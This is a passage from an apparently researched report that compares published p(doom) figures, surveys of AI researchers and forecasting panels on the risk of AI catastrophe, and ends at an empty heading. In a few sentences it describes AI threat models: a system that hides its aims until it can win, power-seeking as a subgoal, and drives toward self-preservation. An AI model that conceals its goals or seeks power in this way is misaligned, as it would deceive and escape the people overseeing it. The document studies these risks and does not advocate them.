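| Vitalik Buterin | 10% | Existential catastrophe | — | — | November 2023 | Yes |
| Vitalik Buterin | 12% | — | — | — | August 2025 | Second-hand |
| Marc Andreessen | 0% | — | — | — | March 2024 | Second-hand |
| Guillaume Verdon | Refuses | AI kills all or most humans | — | — | Late 2023 | Yes |
| Prakash Narayanan (borderline) | "Probably 0%", at most 5% | — | By 2050 | — | 2026 | Yes |
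| Richard Sutton (borderline) | 0% | — | — | — | By June 2025 | Second-hand |

Only six of the 30 rows with a number have both an event and a deadline, and Legg's deadline runs from the arrival of human-level AI. Ten have no event. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) says that individual estimates typically refer to human extinction within the 21st century. None of these rows strictly fits that description, though Yampolskiy's 99.9% over a hundred years comes close. Using the published figures in a model as extinction risks for this century would therefore misrepresent what most of the speakers were estimating.

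Of the five people whose figures are entirely below 10%, only Narayanan is known to have given his in his own words. Yudkowsky's "over 95%" is also second-hand, so comparing it with Andreessen's 0% relies on other people's summaries of both men.

### How far the camps spread

The camps differ much more in their highest figures than in their lowest. Four of the eight safety researchers with figures are at 70% or more, not counting Leike and Karnofsky, whose ranges aren't really estimates. No lab leader is above 50%, and no accelerationist is above 12%. But every camp includes someone reported at 2% or lower, if you count the bottom of Mann's range.

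Adding more names would crowd the upper end further. The best-known online list of p(doom) figures also includes the safety researchers David Krueger at 75%, Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud at 85%, and Connor Leahy at 90% or more. It lists the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, at above 90%.

These are not a random sample of safety researchers. At least four of the list's 39 entries, including Critch's and Duvenaud's, come from a single interview show, Liron Shapira's Doom Debates. Someone else searched 392 podcast episodes for such figures and reported a range of 10% to 99%. A reader objected that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term p(doom), tend to have higher numbers than people who don't. The objection is probably right, so neither an average of the list nor a count of its high figures can show what safety researchers as a group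 believe.

### Percentage points and log-odds

How far apart two figures are depends on the scale. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

| Probability | Whose figure | Odds of doom | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Andreessen | None | Minus infinity |
| 0.01% | LeCun (ceiling) | 1 to 9,999 | −9.2 |
| 2% | Aaronson, 2023 | 1 to 49 | −3.9 |
| 12% | Buterin | 1 to 7.3 | −2.0 |
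| 25% | Amodei, 2025 | 1 to 3 | −1.1 |
| 50% | Irving | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | Yudkowsky (floor) | 19 to 1 | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | Yampolskiy | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

In percentage points, Amodei's 25% is closer to LeCun's 0.01% (25 points away) than to Yudkowsky's 95% (70 points away). In log-odds, it is closer to Yudkowsky's figure (4.0 away) than to LeCun's (8.1 away).

Percentage points are better for estimating expected harm. If all three men meant extinction, moving from 25% to 95% would add far more expected deaths than moving from 0.01% to 25%. Log-odds are better for estimating how much evidence it would take to bring people into agreement. To move from 0.01% to 25%, someone would need evidence about 3,300 times more likely in a world heading for doom than in a safe one. To move from 25% to 95%, they would need evidence 57 times more likely.

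LeCun doesn't seem to have given an exact figure, but the reversal doesn't depend much on it. In log-odds, Amodei is nearer to Yudkowsky than to LeCun unless LeCun's real figure is above about 0.6%. Andreessen's zero is infinitely far from every other figure on this scale, including LeCun's.

Log-odds also give a rough measure of how much of the spread comes from vagueness. In his 2023 post, Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. In log-odds, 33% and 66% are 1.4 apart. In October 2026, Aaronson gave a range of 5–50% depending on the definition of doom, counting all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. The ends of his range are 2.9 apart.

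If these two are typical, a gap of less than about 1.4 between two people may be noise, and different definitions could account for a gap of about 3. LeCun and Yudkowsky are 12.2 apart. Aaronson's 2% and Yampolskiy's 99.9%, both from safety researchers, are 10.8 apart. Adding a condition to only one of the figures would widen such gaps somewhat, but most of each gap must be real disagreement.

### Who is in the 10–25% band

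Amodei, Musk, Bengio and Buterin give figures between 10% and 25%, and so does Hinton once he allows for other people's views. Christiano's 15% and 22% also fall in this range, and Hubinger's "over 10%" may too. The range includes people from all three camps, and its figures differ by at most 1.1 in log-odds. But much of this agreement disappears when only figures for the same event and period are compared.

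Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are the most comparable, since both are for AI killing all humans within ten years. They aren't independent estimates, though, because Hinton was judging Hubinger's number. Musk's 10–20% is also for the end of humanity, but it has no deadline, and Musk took it from Hinton.

The most interesting overlap is between Buterin, an accelerationist, and Hinton, one of the best-known people warning about AI. Buterin's 10% and Hinton's 10–20% measure nearly the same thing, the chance of existential catastrophe with no deadline. But Hinton adjusted his figure for other people's views, and his unadjusted figure doesn't overlap with Buterin's. Buterin hasn't said whether his own number includes a similar adjustment.

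Christiano's estimate falls outside the band on this definition. He gives 22% for takeover alone and 46% in total for humanity irreversibly ruining its future, which includes disasters he wouldn't describe as coming "from AI". The 46% is 2.0 higher than Buterin's 10% in log-odds. That gap is larger than day-to-day noise, but differences in definition can explain it.

Amodei's 25% and Bengio's 20% are roughly comparable because both men count misuse and use a broad sense of doom. But Bengio counts only human-level AI that arrives by 2033, and Amodei gave no time frame.

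Hubinger is very likely more worried than Amodei, even though Hubinger's figure is "over 10%" and Amodei's is 25%. Hubinger was giving the chance of extinction within ten years, while Amodei was giving the chance of things going "really, really badly", with no deadline. Hubinger's figure for that broader outcome must be at least as high as his figure for extinction, and is probably much higher. Amodei has since said that the unconditional chance of AI killing everyone is "not all that high".

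Even figures that match may not show much agreement. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same number, one of whom expects AI to strip humans for their atoms while the other expects a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies. Preventing these two outcomes may require different measures. A reader of Christiano's post put takeover at 24% and doom at 31%, close to several of Christiano's numbers, but left 33% for outcomes that fitted none of the categories. The reader thought the similarity mostly showed how little people can learn from such numbers.

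### Converting periods and conditions

Comparing Hubinger's ten-year figure with Yampolskiy's hundred-year figure requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. The simplest is that it stays the same every year. If the yearly risk is r, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − r)^10. A 10% risk over ten years makes that chance 90%, so r is about 1.05%. At that rate, the risk over the roughly 74 years from September 2026 to the end of 2100 is about 54%, so someone who says 10% for a decade could also truthfully say "more likely than not" by the end of the century.

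But a constant rate is doubtful, because the danger depends on when powerful AI arrives. Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk falls within ten years of its arrival. If powerful AI arrives soon, the decade Hubinger's estimate covers could contain most of the danger, and his figure for 2100 might be only slightly higher than the one he gave. If it arrives in the mid-2030s, most of the danger would come after that decade.

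Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the total risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is harmless and a 50% chance that it carries a 20% risk of extinction every decade. The risk over ten years is again 10%, but the risk by 2100 is about 40% rather than 54%, because each decade of survival makes it more likely that AI is harmless. Without further assumptions, Hubinger's statement implies only that his figure for 2100 is also over 10%.

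Converting a conditional figure to an overall one means multiplying it by the probability of the condition, which someone has to estimate. If superintelligence has an even chance of being built, and there is no danger without it, Irving's 50% becomes 25%. He would probably choose a higher chance, since he expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years. At 90%, his overall figure would be 45%. But he also thinks that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough to slow the race. The 25% therefore illustrates the method but shouldn't go in the table as Irving's view.

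A p(doom) figure can also include the hope that a campaign succeeds. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, puts his at 40%. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* notes that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so his figure would be much higher if he thought a pause was impossible.

### Errors in published lists

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, publishes a list of p(doom) figures that ends with an appeal to join. It warns that people use different definitions and often don't state a time period. But it also ranks the figures alongside one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumps and the yearly risk of a shark attack. The trigger pull has a known risk of one in six at a single moment, while most of the figures around it have no time limit.

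The best-known list misdates some estimates by using the date an editor retrieved the source. It dates the estimate from Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder, to 23 May 2025, although he gave it in 2011, so readers could mistake a 14-year-old figure for his current view. Andreessen's entry has the same error, but its date is only about three months after the article it cites.

Entries also change when the speaker has said nothing new. A copy from early 2026 on PrivacyTools lists Bengio at 50%, while the November version lists him at 20%. Both rely on the same 2023 interview, and the 50% was only one input to his estimate. Someone comparing the two versions would conclude that he had become much less worried during 2026. Karnofsky's entry changed from 50% to 10–90% in the same period, and he hasn't clearly given either as his own estimate.

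The early copy also listed Roko Mijic, known for the Roko's basilisk thought experiment, at between −60% and −50%. That row has since disappeared. A probability can't be negative, so Mijic may have been joking, or he may have meant something like the change in risk due to AI. For example, if the chance of doom were 70% without AI and 20% with it, AI would change the risk by −50 percentage points.

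Hinton gave both 10–20% and roughly 50% in the same session in June 2024, so a move from one to the other needn't mean that he changed his mind. JLW Newsletter (2026) presents his 10–20% as a downward revision from roughly 50% in 2023, while PauseAI gives 10% as his earlier figure and "kinda 50-50" as the recent one.

#### Two misattributed tens

The search of 392 podcast episodes credited Sundar Pichai with about 10%. The best-known list gives that figure to the podcaster Lex Fridman, and Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* shows that the list is right. Fridman said, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%", then asked for Pichai's. Pichai didn't give a number. (The same search put Kokotajlo at around 20%, far below the 70–80% he gave in 2025.)

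Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but thought that if doom became likely, all of humanity would have the same incentive to prevent it, which he described as "a self-modulating aspect". A high p(doom) would therefore help to reduce the risk, provided that people noticed the danger in time. Axios quoted him as optimistic "but" aware of a high risk and ended the quotation there. In the transcript, the "but" comes after the risk and introduces his faith that humanity will rise to the moment, so the shortened quotation makes him sound more worried than he did in full.

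L'Express attributed Hubinger's 10% to Jacob Coxon, and the presenter Geoff Bennett seemed to do the same in a television interview carried by TPT. The confusion is understandable. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) presents the two posts one after the other, and Coxon's is the more dramatic, but only Hubinger's contains a percentage. Fortune (2026) correctly attributes the figure to Hubinger. The mistake matters because Coxon had just resigned, while Hubinger was still leading alignment research at the company they were both describing.

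### Is p(doom) too ambiguous to use?

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that people who want to reduce the risk should drop the term. He lists four versions with different periods and conditions and says there are about ten more. He also describes confusion between people's own impressions and their final estimates.

More fundamentally, he argues that each version depends on a different disputed question. If the deadline is short, the main question may be whether language models can lead to human-level AI at all. If the figure assumes superintelligence, that question no longer matters, and the estimate depends on how hard such a system would be to align. Two people who argue about "p(doom)" without agreeing on which version they mean can be arguing about different questions.

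One of King's readers illustrated this with an invented conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that AI will probably disempower humanity. Bob says his is 5%, meaning that AI probably won't kill everyone, and concludes that building it is worth the risk. Both think disempowerment is very likely and extinction isn't. They disagree about whether disempowerment is an acceptable consequence of building AI, which the two percentages don't show.

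Alice and Bob would have discovered this in a minute if they had written out the event, period and condition. The table states these fairly well for Christiano, Hubinger and Hinton. It can't do so for Hendrycks or Kokotajlo, because they left out definitions that nobody else can supply. For most of the speakers, it also can't show whether they had adjusted for other people's opinions, which made a large difference to Hinton's figure.

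The figures have some value despite their ambiguity. Another of King's readers argued that such guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, making almost any p(doom) compatible with anything from 0% to 100%. Someone pointed out in reply that the factor should apply to the odds. An estimate of 10% then covers roughly 1% to 50%, which is wide but still excludes both LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 95%. Even if LeCun's odds were ten times too low and Hubinger's ten times too high, correcting them would give about 0.1% for LeCun and about 1% for Hubinger.

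King's other objections are about how the term affects people, so a more precise table would not answer them. He thinks explicit probabilities sound strange to most listeners, and that attaching them to an already strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. Campaigners persuaded the public to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously without focusing on probabilities. He also thinks some people use a high p(doom) to signal that they belong to a group. He recommends describing the exact event to people who are comfortable with probability and using ordinary language with everyone else, such as "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology".

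That is sensible advice for a campaigner, but ordinary language has the same ambiguity, and it is harder to notice there. Altman's "big enough to take seriously" and Pichai's "actually pretty high" could each mean 1% or 30%. Readers can at least tell from Hubinger's "over 10%" that he and LeCun disagree.

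## Surveys of AI researchers

Public lists of p(doom) figures can't show what a typical AI researcher thinks. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest survey, the median answer to the main question about extinction was 10%. Most well-known safety researchers give higher figures, and Yann LeCun's is at least a thousand times lower.

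### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts ran this round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

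The general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline and no assumptions about superintelligence. This wording covers nearly the same outcomes as "existential catastrophe", but it might exclude a permanent tyranny of some people over others.

Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%. Portfolio's figures support the 10% and 25% quartiles. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The middle half of researchers' answers therefore runs from about 1% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton's adjusted 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio's 20% fall in the upper part of that range, and Dario Amodei's 25% is at the top of it. LeCun's estimate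 is in the lowest quarter, while those of Daniel Kokotajlo, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky are in the highest.

The sample probably contains too few people from the leading labs, which now publish less at the six venues. The answers also predate the incidents of summer 2026. Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll can't show whether p(doom) has risen, because a respondent could find a major risk very plausible and still put the chance of catastrophe at 2%.

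### Why the mean is higher than the median

The previous round, in October 2023, was larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their mean answer as 16.2%. The 14.4% often quoted for that year probably comes from a version of the question with a 100-year limit.

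| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median, general question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general question | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The mean is higher than the median because a few answers are very high and none can fall below 0% to offset them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16%, much like the real results. If the highest answer were 40% instead, the mean would fall to about 12% and the median wouldn't change.

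The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the question, and once that share passes half, the median is at least 10%. The doubling is therefore weak evidence that researchers have become much more worried.

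### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asks about extinction in four ways. According to its *FAQ*, everyone who finishes the survey answers one of the first three versions below, chosen at random, and also the fourth.

| What respondents estimate | Who answers | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | About half | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | About a quarter | 10% |
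| AI advances cause it within 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |
| Long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Everyone | 5% |

The first two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should hold similar views. Respondents may have given the higher figure because naming a specific danger makes it easier to imagine. Changing the wording moved the median by as much as it moved in the 14 months between the two rounds.

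The answer format may matter far more. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its median, because someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole-number percentage would presumably enter 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, but such rounding makes the lower quartile hard to interpret, since some of the researchers who answered 1% may be nearly as dismissive as LeCun.

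A researcher can also put p(doom) at 10% and still worry more about something else. In the 2024 round, 83% thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though that figure doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

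Surveys that rate harm in general don't translate into a p(doom). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, described its severity levels in terms of physical harm, infrastructure damage, financial loss and intangible harms, such as damage to rights and democracy. Humanity could recover from severe harm of all these kinds.

### The people who don't answer

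About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 didn't reply. If worried researchers are more likely to take part, the results exaggerate the field's concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions, objecting that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

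AI Impacts tries to limit the bias by paying respondents and by leaving risk out of the invitation, which in 2023 described the topic as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question that year finished the survey, so few can have quit over the later questions. The best evidence against a large bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since worry about AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey.

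This shows that committed worriers didn't produce the median, but it doesn't show how many sceptics chose not to respond. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned concerns about the consequences of such research. Some of the known bias would lower the estimates, since people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher probabilities.

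In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano asked how large the response bias might be, and considered a case in which worried researchers are three times as likely to respond as others. At that ratio, if 51% of respondents in the 2024 results gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the share among everyone AI Impacts invited would be roughly (51 ÷ 3) ÷ (51 ÷ 3 + 49), or 26%. The true median would then be below 10%.

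Self-selection can have much larger effects when people know the topic in advance. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

### Surveys of safety researchers

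Safety researchers are a small group, so surveys of them are easier to distort. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed 44 of them in 2021. A reader of *existential risk from ai survey results* was puzzled that their estimates were so much higher than those in surveys of similar people, and suspected that the survey had attracted pessimists or encouraged high answers. Bensinger suggested that some respondents might have anchored on an online discussion of the survey, or been influenced by knowing he thought the risk was high.

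In February 2026, before a summit for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, organisers used a clearer definition, asking attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

That median is two and a half times the one for AI researchers in general, but well below the midpoint of the best-known safety researchers' figures, around 60%. The conditions attached to some of those figures explain part of this difference, and the summit's attendees aren't a random sample. But people who work professionally on AI risk can be expected to be at least as worried as their colleagues elsewhere, and even among them a figure like Yudkowsky's seems unusual.

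### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind researchers' disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5 and said how well they knew various technical concepts, but he didn't ask them for probabilities.

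Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The split resembles the dispute between LeCun and Hinton.

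The two views are less opposed than their names make them sound. In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% but keeps hearing estimates of 50% could easily agree with both.

Respondents who knew less about AI safety were less concerned. Field asked how well they knew instrumental convergence, the idea behind Hinton's worry that AI systems could seek power as a subgoal. Only 21% knew it fairly well or well, and 63% had at most heard the name. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Field also asked about scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well, 15% thought people could always turn AI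 off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people may also read the research because they already worry about AI. The link is fairly weak in any case. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated is −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

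Field's experiment provides little support for the first explanation. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages, three warning about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. This doesn't rule out his explanation, because a few minutes' reading is far less than knowing a field. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave probabilities similar to or only somewhat higher than those from people who hadn't.

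Field reports that safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the research. Only seven may have rated the statements, because all nine of their average ratings are consistent with exactly that number. Their average for "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The gap is large, but so few people, mostly from one programme, can't represent safety researchers in general.

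### Do any surveys cover accelerationists?

None of these surveys sampled accelerationists as a group. Many accelerationists are investors or founders who don't publish at AI conferences, so the invitations wouldn't reach them. Field comes closest by asking when people should build AGI, which he defines as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents who wanted it "soon, but not as fast as possible" agreed only mildly that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, with an average rating of 3.4, where 3 is neutral. Those who never wanted it gave an average of 1.8.

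AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Those who chose a faster pace share that preference with accelerationists but don't necessarily campaign for it. They could all be among the 49% of researchers who put the risk below 10%. But 63% chose the current pace or a faster one, so at least 14% of researchers must combine that preference with a p(doom) of 10% or more. Vitalik Buterin's 12% is therefore less unusual among people who favour speed than the public lists suggest.

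### How far the lists exaggerate the extremes

The lists overrepresent high estimates more clearly than low ones. Twenty of the people compared so far have a usable figure, and the best-known list adds five more, from David Krueger to Max Tegmark. Nine of these 25 people (36%) give an estimate of 70% or more. In the 2024 survey, only 26% of researchers gave 25% or more, so the share who gave 70% or more must be smaller still.

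At the other end, four of the 25 (16%) are below 1%: LeCun, Marc Andreessen, Richard Sutton and Prakash Narayanan. About a quarter of surveyed researchers gave 1% or less. The comparison is rough, partly because some of those researchers gave exactly 1%. But if anything, the lists underrepresent people who think the danger is small, perhaps because few researchers who aren't worried see a reason to announce a number.

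## Forecasting panels and the dispute over reliability

A researcher who answers a survey can pick a number in seconds and never has to defend it. Organisers of forecasting panels define the event exactly, set a deadline and have participants exchange reasons, and they often recruit people with good forecasting records. The resulting figures are clearer than most of those on the public lists, but critics doubt that they are reliable enough to guide governments.

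### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the tournament brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and specialists in dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

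According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The Black Death might not qualify as a catastrophe, because it killed about a fifth of humanity over decades.

Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers offered participants money for persuading others, predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and guessing other participants' answers. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard about questions that won't be settled for decades. It works only if careful thought brings them closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess one another's answers.

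The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The figures for an AI catastrophe were 12% and 2.1%. Extinction makes up about a quarter of the experts' figure for catastrophe and a little under a fifth of the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen than about how deadly it would be.

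The experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the chance of AI extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Months of argument did little to narrow the gaps. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and had put the chance at 33%, found it awkward that both groups' estimates were so far below his. He later wrote that he had lowered his estimate because of the result.

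### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament's participants also made forecasts about AI progress, some of which can now be checked. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Experts had given chances of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results AI systems achieved on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four outcomes, experts had given an average chance of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, according to Longterm Wiki.

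If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' figures would imply a 1-in-500 chance of all of them happening. But fast progress makes each more likely, so the experts probably made one large mistake about speed rather than four separate ones. Jacob Steinhardt's *Forecasting AI overview* describes an earlier competition whose forecasters also underestimated progress, two years in a row, although forecasters on the Metaculus platform did better.

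These errors are a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. They also slightly favour the experts, who were less wrong about AI and more worried about it. But forecasters could still be right that AI won't kill a tenth of humanity even if they misjudged when it would win mathematics medals.

### The expert panel of 2026

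The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Forecasters estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In one, progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

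| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher under rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Weighting the two scenarios equally, and ignoring anything in between, gives an overall risk of 6% by 2100.

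Multiplying the tournament superforecasters' 2.1% by the factor of five gives about 10%, close to the experts' 12%. This is a rough ceiling on the corrected estimate, because the superforecasters presumably gave rapid progress some chance already. Their mistake about speed could therefore account for most of the gap between the two groups, but only if they agree with the 2026 experts about how much speed matters.

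These answers predate the attack on Hugging Face in July. They also exclude any AI takeover that most people survive, so the panel's 10% isn't comparable with the AI Impacts survey's 10%, which covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline.

Participants thought a much smaller disaster was likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. For the experts, this implies roughly a 16% chance of one by then.

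Another panel was far more pessimistic about the near future. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated that, if people carry on as now, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They used the Delphi method, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes. Over three rounds in late 2025, they rated each risk anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and revised their answers.

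Their bar for catastrophe was much lower. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary by the researchers, defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of civilisation. Ten per cent of humanity, by comparison, is about 800 million people. Even so, the two panels are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes within the five years would be at least 85%, against the 16% implied by the other panel for an event that could be much smaller. Overlap between the risks and the inclusion of intangible damage may explain much of the difference, but panels can still give different answers when the questions are exact and the forecasters exchange reasons.

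### AI forecasters and smaller losses

Tetlock is also part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose forecasters are AI systems. Harford reports that their forecasts put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Their forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%.

An AI forecaster is typically a language model with software that helps it gather information and estimate a probability from it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that one of them read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents to answer a single question. Its author, who works with the company that makes that forecaster, thinks such a system can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

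AI forecasters have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises Metaculus analyses up to May, found that the best human forecasters were still ahead. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched them on its own test, ForecastBench, and by November Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that AI systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics. Good results there don't show that a system can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions that begin by assuming some other event.

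General-purpose language models give higher estimates of existential risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports a mean of 10.2%, with 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models answered AI Impacts' broader question, so their higher figure doesn't contradict the Outlook. Their estimates vary far less than those of human researchers, but the models were trained on much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence. The estimate rises with a model's price, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end.

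The Outlook's most useful feature may be its range of questions, which start with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from them. If small AI disasters turn out to be more common than the forecasters expected, the forecasters have probably underestimated the large ones too.

How much this helps depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI causes a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths once a decade. A disaster that kills 10% of humanity would be about 800,000 times larger. It would happen about once every 9,000 years if frequency falls with the square root of size, or once every 8 million years if frequency falls in direct proportion to size. Nobody knows which rule fits AI, and both estimates hold only if the danger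 stays the same as the technology changes.

Small losses could also mislead forecasters about the risk of a major disaster, in either direction. Holden Karnofsky fears a system that hides its aims until it can win, and such a system might cause no minor disasters first. But a minor disaster might frighten governments into preventing a major one, as some members of the 2026 panel expect.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for early evidence more systematically. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and came up with 75 questions whose answers would change the experts' minds about the risk. A question is useful if a worried person and a sceptic would respond differently to the answer, or if both would revise their estimates a lot.

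### The case against using the figures in policy

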